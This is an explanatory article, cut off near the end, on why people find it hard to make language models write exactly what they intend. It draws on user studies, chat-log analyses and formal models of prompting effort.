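# Why users struggle to control what a language model writes: keywords, facts and intended meaning

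## What does it mean to lack control over text that a language model writes?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by choosing pieces one after another. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do many phone keyboards and email programs that offer to finish a sentence. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that writing was the most common work-related use.

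People who write with a language model often want the text to include something specific, such as a date or a point they care about. Control is the degree to which the finished text contains what the user wanted and nothing they did not want. A user can lack control over text that is fluent, sensible and pleasant to read.

Take a small case. Someone wants to send a birthday email to a friend, Jonas. The email must say that the two of them will meet on Friday 13 March at 7 in the evening at Café Ludmila. The writer doesn't much mind how the rest goes. (The task is a stricter version of one that Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022), in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, gave to people writing on phones, many of whom complained of a lack of control.)

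### How a language model writes

A model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name like Ludmila may take several.

The user supplies a prompt, the text the model has before it writes anything. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities from the prompt plus that token, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

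In an example from Barolo, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the remaining 78% spread over thousands of other tokens. The procedure for choosing a token from these probabilities is called decoding. A procedure that always picks the most probable token will write "participants" every time, while one that draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, will write it about one time in twelve, even though the model is the same. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that the model's output is the whole set of probabilities, with no "best" word in it, and that choosing a word is a separate decision that needs its own criterion.

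The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This formula has no term for a requirement such as "the email must name Café Ludmila". The user's wishes affect the text through the prompt. The model is very unlikely to come up with the café's name if the prompt doesn't mention it, but may be very likely to include it if the prompt does. Even then, the chance of getting several details right at once is lower than the chance of getting each one right. Suppose the day, date, time and place each come out right 90% of the time, independently of one another. Then all four are right in about 66% of emails, and the user has to fix about a third of them.

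### Why the text tends toward the usual

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. As Barolo explains, patterns that are overrepresented in that text become overrepresented in the output. Far more birthday messages contain some version of "we should catch up soon" than an appointment on 13 March, so a model given no other guidance will tend to write "soon".

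Some early research suggested that language models write blander and more repetitive text than the text they were trained on. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) found that the standard training objective leads a model to give repetition and frequent words too much probability compared with human writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that decoding methods that search for the most probable text produce bland or incoherent writing and sometimes get stuck in loops. Both papers studied models from 2019 or earlier, which were far weaker than today's.

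Developers turn a raw model into a chat assistant by training it further, partly on human judgments of which answers are better. This gives the model a second push toward typical text, because people tend to prefer what is familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that human raters favour responses to which a raw model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Researchers call this preference typicality bias.

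*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how much the further training changes a model's writing. In two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, the model from each stage of training wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, with the same decoding settings. A raw model from the other family then processed the stories one token at a time, and the researchers recorded the probability it had given to each token that came next. The further training made OLMo-2's stories 7 to 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24 to 25% less. For Zephyr's first stage of further training, this means the geometric average probability of a token rose from about 12% to about 21%.

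These results come from small models writing fiction, so the percentages can't safely be applied to emails written by a current assistant. Researchers also disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. Nik Khah and Bahreini saw nearly all of the drop when the models learned to imitate example answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that places it later, in the training on human preferences. The tendency isn't universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models, on some datasets, produce text that is more varied than it should be. But more variety wouldn't solve the birthday email writer's problem, because a model that varies its suggestions wildly is still very unlikely to suggest Café Ludmila.

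### Continuing, instructing, revising

*A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (Lee, Gero and colleagues, 2024) reviews 115 papers on writing tools and distinguishes between tools that users can steer explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Users steered early language models mostly implicitly, because those models could only continue a text.

GPT-2 is the standard example. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, trained it on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word. The user typed an opening and the model continued it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the model "chameleon-like" because its output took on the style and content of the opening. Getting a good result usually took a few tries. About half of the attempts were reasonable on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly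 on technical or obscure ones.

A GPT-2 user could choose the opening, try again, and edit the output. Our writer might type "Happy birthday, Jonas! We're meeting on" and get "Saturday" instead of "Friday 13 March". The reliable way to get the right date, time and café into the email is to type them, which means writing the only important sentence without the model's help.

Typing a request instead of an opening didn't reliably help, because such a model treats a request as one more text to continue. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. "Text on a random webpage" could plausibly continue with a list of similar topics. A newer model, InstructGPT, replied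 that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made that newer model from GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer, and used its scores to adjust the first model. The contractors preferred the new model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of full-size GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*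 (2022) suggests that the procedure mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

An instruction lets the user specify much more than an opening does. The user can list the day, time and place in any order before the model writes any of the email, and can also set requirements for the text itself ("keep it under 80 words"). But the instruction is still part of the prompt, so it changes the probabilities of what the model writes, often drastically, without guaranteeing the result. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3 but could still fail to follow instructions. Models have become far better at this since 2022, though they still write one token at a time.

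The third way of working is to revise a draft in conversation. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on dialogues using much the same method (OpenAI, 2022). Users could now read a draft and ask for changes, such as adding the café's name or dropping the last line. The prompt includes the conversation so far, including the draft. If the model answers with a complete new version, it generates every token again, so a date that was right in the first draft may be wrong in the next.

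When OpenAI released the model, it listed some weaknesses that affect control. A slight rewording of a question could change the answer. The model tended to be wordy, partly because the people training it had preferred longer answers that looked more complete. When a request was ambiguous, the model usually answered one reading of it, though a clarifying question would have been better.

Fortune (2025), reporting on the study by Chatterji and colleagues, said that writing made up 42% of work-related ChatGPT messages and that about two-thirds of those writing requests asked for changes to existing text. A user who brings a draft already has some of the right words and facts on the page and wants the model to keep them while revising the draft.

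### Words, facts and meaning

"The email must say that we're meeting on Friday 13 March at 7 at Café Ludmila" bundles together three demands. The weakest is that certain words appear. Here is an invented output that meets it:

> Happy birthday, Jonas! I hope Friday 13 March is treating you well. Have you tried Café Ludmila? It opens at 7. Let's meet soon!

A simple program that searched the text for "Friday 13 March", "7", "Café Ludmila" and "meet" would find all four, but Jonas would not see an appointment in it. He would also conclude that today is 13 March and read an opening time that nobody supplied.

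The second demand is that the facts come out right. One can check this by breaking the request into claims, short statements that a reader can check one by one against a source: the friends will meet on Friday 13 March, at 7 in the evening, at Café Ludmila. A text is faithful if it agrees with the supplied facts and omits, alters or adds none. Faithfulness doesn't require the exact words. "See you on the second Friday in March, seven in the evening, at Ludmila's" would fail the word search on all four items, and Jonas would still turn up at the right table at the right time. (If the 13th is a Friday, it is always the second one.)

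Now suppose the model gets both the words and the facts right:

> Dear Jonas, we will meet on Friday 13 March at 7 pm at Café Ludmila. Please be on time. Happy birthday.

Every claim in the email is correct, but it reads like a formal legal notice, with the birthday added as an afterthought. The writer meant something like "I'm glad you're my friend, and I've planned an evening for us", and the email doesn't convey that. The third demand is that the text as a whole conveys what the writer means, which includes its emphasis, order, tone and what a reader will infer.

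The line between facts and meaning can be hard to draw, because some failures of meaning are failures to write down all the facts. If "we will meet" becomes "we could meet", the day, time and place stay the same, but a settled plan has turned into a proposal, and Jonas may reply that he's busy. A checker who listed only the day, time and place would miss the change, but would catch it if the list also included "the meeting is already arranged".

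For any real letter, I think not all of them are, because the writer may have no list to give.

A program can check whether an email contains certain words, and a person with the list of claims can check the facts. Only the user can decide whether the email means the right thing, and they may not know what they want it to mean until they read a draft they dislike.

### True, but not what the writer wanted said

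Much of the public worry about language models concerns false statements about the world. Lack of control is a separate problem, although the two overlap. The sentence "Friday 13 March is the day before Albert Einstein's birthday" is true, but the writer did not ask for it. If the writer has misremembered and Café Ludmila closes at 6, an email that tells Jonas to come at 7 is still exactly what the writer asked for, even though the plan won't work. A novelist can also reasonably ask for something false, such as a scene in a café on the Moon.

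The overlap exists because most people want their emails to be true. Ouyang and colleagues count truthfulness among a user's implicit intentions, alongside explicit ones such as the instructions themselves. But they measured truth about the world and agreement with the user's material separately. For truth, they used TruthfulQA, a set of test questions, on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. For agreement, they used tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of those cases and InstructGPT in 21%.

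The second measure is much closer to what the writer of the birthday email needs, but it only detects made-up additions. If the email wished Jonas a happy birthday but left out the café, the measure would not detect the omission.

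## What did users of writing tools complain about?

Lehmann and colleagues had 18 people write short texts, such as a birthday email, on their phones, partly with two tools that ran on GPT-2. Twelve named lack of control as a disadvantage of one of the tools. Eight said it was hard to include particular facts or to express exactly what they wanted to say.

### Two tools on a phone

With both tools, the user typed the beginning of a text. In the first tool, the model then continued it on its own at one word per second, nearly twice as fast as people usually type on a phone. The user could stop the model, delete or change anything, and start it again. The researchers wanted to reverse the usual roles by having the model write and the person correct.

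The second tool was more like the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. When the user stopped typing for two seconds, it offered three continuations of up to twelve words each. The user could tap one to add it to the text, ask for three new ones, or ignore them.

Each participant wrote a birthday email and a short story about a holiday, once with each tool and once by plain typing. The email had to wish a friend all the best and mention that the two of them had to meet again some time. It didn't have to name a day or a café, so the task was much easier than the one for Jonas. The same people used both tools, and both ran on the same model, so the differences between the tools mostly reflect their design.

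| Measure | Plain typing | Text that writes itself | List of three suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per text | 325 | 341 | 171 |
| Backspaces per text | 46 | 188 | 40 |
| Backspaces in a row, average | 3.0 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| Time in seconds, without waiting for the model | 146 | 212 | 189 |
| Length in characters | 260 | 338 | 340 |
| "I am satisfied with the text", median from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
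| "I feel like I am the author", median from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

People pressed slightly more keys when the tool generated text for them than when they typed everything themselves. More than half of those key presses were backspaces, compared with about one in seven for plain typing. They deleted about five characters for every nine in the finished text.

A text written with the first tool had about 14 corrections (runs of backspaces), compared with about 16 in a typed text, but each run was four times as long. Fixing a typo in "Friday" takes a few backspaces, but a user who looks up and finds that the model has written "Saturday, just like last year when your sister came" has to delete everything back to the point where it went wrong. One participant complained that deleting long passages by hand was slow and risked new mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues suggest a rewind function.

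With the list, people could reject a bad continuation before it entered the text, so they deleted no more than with plain typing. They also pressed about half as many keys. But they took 43 seconds longer, and five participants mentioned how long it took to find the right suggestion. Neither tool saved time, even with the model's computing time left out.

### Facts, keywords and a model of one's own

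Users made these complaints in response to open questions at the end of the session. For the tool that wrote by itself, seven people wanted a way to enter keywords or themes. One of them described keywords as guideposts, words that the text should definitely include. Seven wanted a better language model. Eight struggled with "special facts" or with exact expression. That count combines two of the demands in the birthday email, facts and meaning, so it doesn't show which of the two bothered more people.

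Complaints about the list were milder. Four people said the suggestions were sometimes unusable. Three wanted a model adapted to the individual writer, and four hoped for better and more suitable suggestions. The requests fit the tools that prompted them, since keywords would help a user who has no say in what comes next, while an adapted model would help one who can choose but doesn't like the choices.

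Fourteen participants preferred the list to the self-writing text for the birthday email, and 13 gave better control as a reason. But 14 also said they would rather type the email themselves than use either tool. Eight of them found it easier to add personal information that way, and seven mentioned control. For the holiday story, 11 preferred plain typing, and six of them said the text came out more precise and more personal.

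Eleven people named inspiration as an advantage of self-writing text. One participant, who found it hard to think of something new for every friend's birthday, was happy to take an idea from the model and reword it. A tool like this suits a writer who hasn't decided what to say, but once the writer has decided, nearly everything the model might add is wrong.

### How far to trust 18 people

The study had only 18 participants, aged 18 to 33, and 14 of them were men. The researchers recruited them through social networks and email lists. Most spoke German with the experimenter but had to write in English, and even beginners in English could take part. It's hard to say how writing in English affected the results. People writing in a foreign language may welcome ready-made phrases, or they may struggle to fix a sentence that has gone wrong.

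The complaint counts are probably too low, if anything, because the questionnaire asked about disadvantages and features that might improve the tool without listing any. Seven people suggested keywords unprompted, and others might well have agreed if asked. But nobody got to try keywords, so the suggestion isn't evidence that they would have worked.

The biggest reservation is that the participants used GPT-2, which took no instructions, so part of what they complained about was a limitation that developers have since removed. It would take studies of other writers and later models to find out whether the complaint went away too.

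### Novelists who lost their plots

Professional writers had made similar complaints about GPT-2 two years earlier. For *How Novelists Use Generative Language Models*, Calderwood, Qiu and colleagues (2020) watched four published novelists work with two websites for an hour each. One site wrote a long continuation that the user couldn't edit. The other offered three short suggestions. All four novelists chose the short suggestions when they had to write the best piece they could, generally because the longer text was more random and gave them less control. This matches what the phone users preferred.

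All four novelists also said that the model drifted from the direction they intended. It seemed to favour the first person even when they were writing in the second or third. A quarter of their requests for suggestions were repeats at the same point in the text, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the writers were determined to find something useful. The novelists were more willing to follow the model in an unexpected direction in a new piece than in one they had already planned. One liked the tool because he usually rejected its suggestions. He compared using it to flipping a coin and noticing, while it is in the air, which side you hope for.

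Unlike GPT-2, a later tool from Google called Wordcraft accepted requests. It was a text editor connected to LaMDA, a language model that Google had trained on dialogue and web pages. Users could select a sentence and ask for a "more melodramatic" version, or type any other request. Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues commissioned 13 published writers to write stories of 1,000 to 1,500 words with Wordcraft over eight weeks, a study they describe in *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022).

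The writers still had trouble getting what they wanted. Three of them, Robin Sloan, Aaron Winslow and Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, abandoned the stories they had planned and wrote ones that suited the suggestions better. Wijeratne had tried to write about a fantasy town whose heroes were cartographers and builders, but the suggestions kept turning it into a story about a warrior fighting off invaders. Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas wanted a lesbian romance, but the tool kept suggesting a male character or a conversation about friendship. Nearly all the writers noticed a bland default voice. Asking for the style of Gertrude Stein seemed to work, but asking for Franz Kafka's failed, and nobody could see why.

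Some problems came from text that the writers never saw. Wordcraft turned each click into a prompt that began with a few worked examples. Several of these contained the name Sarah, so the tool tried to put a character named Sarah into every participant's story. The prompt was also limited to 1,024 tokens. When the story and examples together exceeded this limit, the program cut part of one or the other, so the prompt might no longer include a fact from the story's first page. Writers who knew something about language models repeatedly asked to see and edit the real prompt, and to set how random the output was.

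Ippolito and colleagues say they can't always tell the tool's faults from the model's. Sarah was clearly the tool's fault, but the bland voice could have come from the model's training, the simple language of the examples, or both. The group was also small, and many of its members already had firm views about AI and writing. Still, being able to make requests changed the complaint without removing it. The phone users had no way to ask for what they wanted, while the Wordcraft writers could ask but couldn't predict what they would get.

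Losing control wasn't always unpleasant. Winslow reported more fun, and more original stories, when he let Wordcraft guide him than when he used it for ideas he already had. That may suit a novelist, but someone who has booked a table at Café Ludmila needs the model to get the details right.

### Asking again

In chat logs, people write for their own purposes, with models that follow instructions far better than LaMDA did. The largest study of these logs is *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025). It analysed about 250,000 English writing sessions from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The sessions date from April 2023 to October 2024. GPT-4o sorted everything users wrote after their original request into types.

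Users followed up by restating the request, expanding on it, asking questions about the output, asking for more outputs, changing the style, or adding content. Each occurred in roughly 18 to 30% of sessions. Open praise, open complaints and simple courtesies were rare, at 1 to 5%. A developer who relies on open complaints will therefore hear from very few unhappy users.

Two of the researchers read samples of the sessions in which added content was most prominent and found that users "overwhelmingly" added things that only they were likely to know, such as their own skills in a cover letter or a personal story in a speech. Eight of the phone users had preferred to type their birthday email for much the same reason. GPT-2 gave its users no way to state such facts in advance, whereas the chat users could have put them in the first request but didn't. A model can't be expected to supply them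 otherwise.

This also means a follow-up isn't necessarily a failure of control. A user who notices that the draft lacks the café, asks for it, and gets it has the right text after one more message. The logs record the number of extra messages but not whether the final version was right.

The percentages leave out people who took the first draft and left, whether they were satisfied or had given up, because Mysore and colleagues kept only sessions with at least two messages from the user. The researchers also checked the automatic sorting of follow-ups by hand and found it correct in 79% of cases for Bing Copilot and 85% for WildChat. Most errors were mix-ups between two kinds of change to the text, such as a change of style and an addition.

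Restated requests are hard to interpret, even though they look like the best sign that a text missed the user's intent. Mysore and colleagues leave open why people restate requests, and suggest that a revised prompt can carry many kinds of feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives two examples of users who repeated a request without explaining what was wrong. One asked for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, then asked again with the word "Best" added. That user presumably wasn't satisfied, but "Best" gives the model almost no information about what to change. The other asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, and then for 20 more. This user may just as well have liked the second batch.

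Studies from 2026 look for repetition in chats of all kinds, not only writing. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) compares the wording of a user's prompts, leaving out short acknowledgements such as "ok thanks", and treats near-repeats as a possible sign that the previous answer didn't settle the request. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) reports that users expressed dissatisfaction in 147 of 824 messages (18%) in a set of English conversations and 50 of 192 (26%) in a Japanese set. It also describes a user who made nearly the same request twice in nearly the same words. One detection method missed this case because it looked for changes in the user's style.

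*MonitrLLM* (2026) collected users' own ratings and notes on a few dozen conversations. It describes a pattern in which the model answers a different question from the one the user intended, and the user has to restate constraints over several turns. One participant, who was writing code, wanted small changes to existing commands but kept getting entirely new ones. Another gave up and did part of the coding alone, much as the phone users went back to typing.

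The logs show that people regularly have to ask more than once, and that what they add is often a fact missing from the prompt. But none of these percentages measures how often a text misses what the writer meant. The samples from 2026 are small and cover every kind of task, and the big study of writing counts what users did next but doesn't record their reasons.

### People who felt in control

By contrast, participants in one experiment felt firmly in control. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter in up to 20 minutes. They used a modified version of CoAuthor, a research editor, running on a version of GPT-3.5. They could press the Tab key to get up to five short suggestions, and type instructions such as "use positive language" in a separate box.

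Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked. The researchers expected the second group to feel more in control, but both groups reported a similarly strong sense of control and ownership. Both averaged about 3.9 on a combined ownership scale from 1 to 5.

In interviews, participants said they never had to use the tool. They could ask for suggestions when they wanted them, reject them all, and delete whatever they didn't like. The suggestions were short, so participants had to do much of the writing themselves. One person contrasted this with ChatGPT, which "just writes the whole thing".

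The experiment doesn't really contradict the phone study. CoAuthor worked like the suggestion list, which the phone users had also preferred for the control it gave them. The participants typed about 60% of the characters in their letters. The task required at least one personal experience, which they could type themselves. They controlled the facts because they supplied most of them by hand, so their control is only weak evidence of how well the model would have included those facts on request.

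### When feeling and fact part

People can report a strong sense of control over a text even when it contains things they didn't want. In the CoAuthor experiment, the researchers could check for this because they had planted a spelling or grammar mistake, which a job applicant wouldn't want, in two of every five suggestions.

Most participants noticed mistakes in the suggestions. Nobody described accepting a flawed suggestion without fixing it, but judging from the logs, some people seem to have done so. Of the suggestions participants accepted, 15% were flawed in the group with the short video and 23% in the group that had learned how the tool worked. Picking at random would have given 40%, so both groups filtered out some flawed suggestions but not all. The better-informed group also handed in letters with more errors per word, yet felt no less in control and found the tool somewhat easier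 to use.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the tool too much. That is plausible, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. In a pilot with eight people, the result was reversed, with flaws in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the less-informed group and 11% of those accepted by the better-informed group. The better-informed group in the main study also had fewer native speakers of English, and the gap in accepted mistakes was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for this. There is stronger evidence that people in both groups felt in control of letters that contained unwanted mistakes.

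Feelings of authorship can also be misleading. Seven participants put their own contribution at about 75 to 85%, well above the 60% of characters that people typed on average. They weren't necessarily wrong, because they were counting something other than characters. One of them estimated 80 to 85% because the experiences were their own, but said that CoAuthor had helped to word most of the letter. A person can supply the facts and have much less control over the phrasing, and a single rating of control doesn't separate the two.

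In the phone study, people who used the suggestion list pressed half as many keys as those who corrected text that the tool wrote on its own, yet they felt more like the author. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the kind of action affects this feeling more than the number of actions. People apparently experience choosing a phrase as writing and deleting someone else's phrase as editing. But the list also changed the texts, which were about 30% longer than typed ones, and participants said the tool had influenced the wording.

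People can also have some control over a text yet feel less satisfied with it and less like its author. They could delete anything they disliked in self-writing text before handing it in, but they still gave it the lowest ratings for satisfaction and authorship. Public claims of authorship can also differ from how people feel. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) describes an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people tend to regard generated text as belonging to the AI but refrain from saying so publicly.

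Suggestions can also change what the writer wants, which is a harder problem. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier work by Jakesch and colleagues, which found that a model's suggestions can sway people's opinions while they write an argument, even when the suggestions conflict with the view they started with. Such a writer may honestly find that the finished essay says what they think, so whether they had control depends on whether the essay is compared with what they wanted before or after writing it. The three Wordcraft writers knew that they had abandoned their stories, but someone whose opinion shifts slightly over several accepted sentences may not notice, and would have no reason to complain.

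## Why is it hard to tell a model what to write?

Even the best language model cannot state the date, time and place of Jonas's appointment unless it is given them, and we can calculate how much information those details contain.

### Counting what the user must supply

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures how unexpected a text is. The surprise of a text, in bits, is

$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt})$$

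A text with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its surprise is the sum of its tokens' surprises.

Suppose the prompt asks for a birthday email to Jonas that proposes a meeting. If the model has written "Happy" and gives "birthday" a probability of 95%, that word has a surprise of only 0.07 bits. Greetings and good wishes add almost no surprise, because the model would have written something like them anyway.

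The appointment is different. With 365 possible dates, 24 possible hours and 1,000 possible venues, all equally likely, there are about 8.8 million combinations. Picking out one of them takes 23 bits: 8.5 for the date, 4.6 for the hour and 10 for the venue. (The word "Friday" adds nothing, because the date already fixes the day of the week.)

The combinations aren't equally likely, since few people meet for a birthday drink at 4 in the morning. Suppose the model gives 7 in the evening a probability of one in four and spreads the date evenly over the next 30 days. The chance of guessing the right appointment is then one in 120,000, so specifying it takes about 17 bits. A better model might reduce that by a few bits, but not to zero, because two writers who type the same prompt but have booked different tables get the same probabilities, and no model can be reliably right for both. A model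 with access to the writer's calendar could look up the appointment, but the calendar would then be supplying the missing bits.

Still, 23 bits is very little, since three characters of ordinary computer text take up 24. Typing "13 March, 7 pm, Café Ludmila" is more than enough, so this argument explains why the user has to say something but not why saying it is hard.

Wishes that have no short name are harder to convey. A writer who wants the email to sound like an old friend would accept thousands of different texts, so the amount of information the model needs depends on the total probability of all the acceptable ones. If one draft in eight sounds right, the model needs only 3 bits. But there may be no obvious phrase that conveys those 3 bits, and the writer may have to try several.

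### When explaining isn't worth the effort

Users can also decide that getting closer to what they want isn't worth more typing. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. They illustrate it by asking ChatGPT for an abstract of their own paper. The first abstract was usable but too long for their taste, and it didn't mention what type of model they had used. A longer prompt, with a word limit and a list of points to cover, produced an abstract closer to what they wanted.

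In their model, a preference is a single number θ, such as how formal an email should be. Preferences in the population follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the AI assistant starts out with exactly this curve. A user's message gives the assistant a noisy reading *s* of θ. The more effort the user puts in, the smaller the noise σ<sub>U</sub>. The assistant then produces its best estimate of what the user wants:

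$$\hat\theta = w\,s + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}$$

A vague message gets a weight *w* near 0, so the output stays close to the default, μ. A precise message gets a weight near 1. The user chooses the amount of noise that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] + \lambda \cdot \tfrac12 \ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_U^2}\Big)$$

The first term is the mismatch between the output and the preference. The second is the effort, which is the information in the message (measured with natural logarithms instead of in bits) multiplied by a weight λ. The user can instead write the text without the assistant, which takes a fixed amount of effort and produces exactly θ.

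Castro and colleagues illustrate the result with σ and λ both set to 1 and the cost of working alone set to 1.4. Solving the equations for these values shows that anyone within 0.87 standard deviations of the average, about 61% of people, does best to explain nothing and accept the default. Someone two standard deviations out sends a message and gets an output that averages about 1.6 standard deviations out. Only people about four or more standard deviations from the average write the text themselves.

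So the more unusual a person's preference, the greater their combined effort and mismatch when using the assistant, until they stop using it. But the people whose texts end up furthest from what they wanted have only mildly unusual preferences, just close enough to the default that they accept it rather than explain what they want. With these numbers, their squared error is about 0.75, compared with 0.36 for someone two standard deviations from the mean, who had good reason to explain.

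On average, the assistant moves every user's text toward the mean, so the texts vary less than the preferences behind them. Unusual users lose more if the assistant starts from a narrower distribution of preferences than the real one. Chat training could cause this by pushing the model toward typical text. Castro and colleagues also consider an assistant that developers retrain on its own users' texts. If everyone has to use it and preferences have an upper and lower limit, everyone gets the default after a finite number of rounds. This doesn't happen if people can work alone, because those with the most unusual preferences write without the assistant and their texts bring variety back into the training data.

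These results come from theorems and simulations, and no one measured people's effort to set λ. The model also assumes that the assistant makes no mistakes and that users can predict how well it will serve them. Even under these favorable assumptions, users can end up with texts they don't quite want, because explaining what they want takes work.

Approximate control suits matters of degree, such as length or formality, where a small error matters little, but facts must be exact. If a model confused Thursday 12 March with Friday 13 March in a message inviting Jonas to a café, he would go on the wrong day.

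### Finding out what one wants to say

The model also relies on users knowing exactly what they want, but *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that they often don't. Its "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that would get a good result. The paper divides this gulf into three problems: working out what the task should be, putting it into instructions, and knowing what to expect from the output.

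For example, a user can type "Write a toast for Taylor" in a few seconds. A better prompt would include the facts that Taylor is the user's best friend and is retiring, and would ask for a funny toast of about five minutes that wishes Taylor well on the golf course. To write that prompt, the user has to plan the toast, which is much of the work they hoped to avoid.

People who write a text themselves usually keep planning as they write. Subramonyam and colleagues rely on a well-known account of writing by Hayes and Flower, in which planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing the result happen together. Writers get their next idea from a sentence on the page, or see from it that the last idea was wrong. Someone writing a prompt doesn't get these cues. Even a familiar task is hard to describe in the abstract. People explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich leave out steps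 they would remember while making one.

Skipping the planning also makes the draft harder to judge. A user who never thought about what the toast should contain has little to compare the draft with. Subramonyam and colleagues expect such users to fix on the first draft and polish it, when a completely different one might have been better. They base this on older research into problem solving and design, and did not test it on people using chat assistants. But it fits the chat logs, where people often added personal facts only after seeing a draft. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf as a core challenge, and calls for easier ways to guide models and for models that understand their users better.

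### Guessing what can go without saying

Even users who know what they want have to decide what to mention. Someone requesting a birthday email to Jonas wouldn't normally write "use complete sentences" or "don't insult him". People also leave things out when they talk to each other, but they have a fair idea of what the other person will take for granted, which is harder to judge with a model.

This is harder to judge with a language model. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining computer code. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of them. They then checked the outputs against all 20, using either a simple program or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's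 text). The judge model agreed with human checkers about 96% of the time.

The models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41% of cases. This share was highest for formatting requirements (71%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather (23%). On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the success rate by about 23%.

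Even people who write prompts for a living seem to misjudge which requirements they need to state. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts already in use, and the models met 65% of those without being told. Such prompts may therefore contain many unnecessary words, and the requirements that do need stating are easy to overlook.

A model's defaults for details the prompt leaves out can also change without notice. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, prompts that didn't ask for easy-to-skim outputs became 48% less likely to produce them. A user who relied on the old default would have had to notice the change by reading the outputs.

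Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem. As the number of stated requirements rose from one to 19, the models' success on them fell by as much as 19%, with the largest drop in the smaller Llama model. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so that figure probably overstates the problem for current ones. Yang and colleagues also say that underspecified prompts matter less to ordinary users than to developers. A developer's prompt has to work for thousands of conversations, while someone writing to Jonas needs only one good email.

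### Instructions that people couldn't think of

Users also have to find wording that works. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise try, and fail, to design prompts. Citing this study, Yang and colleagues describe a common routine in which people write a prompt, notice something wrong with the output, add an instruction and try again. This fixes the faults they notice, but because even a slight rewording can change the output, they learn little about which words made the difference.

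The phone users who complained about GPT-2 had wanted to enter keywords. A later study that Lehmann also worked on, *Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023), gave people a box for doing so. Its 129 participants each wrote five short stories or opinion pieces, with about five minutes per text. They wrote one text without help. For the other four, a version of GPT-3 offered either one suggestion or three, with or without a box for instructions such as "suggest a place".

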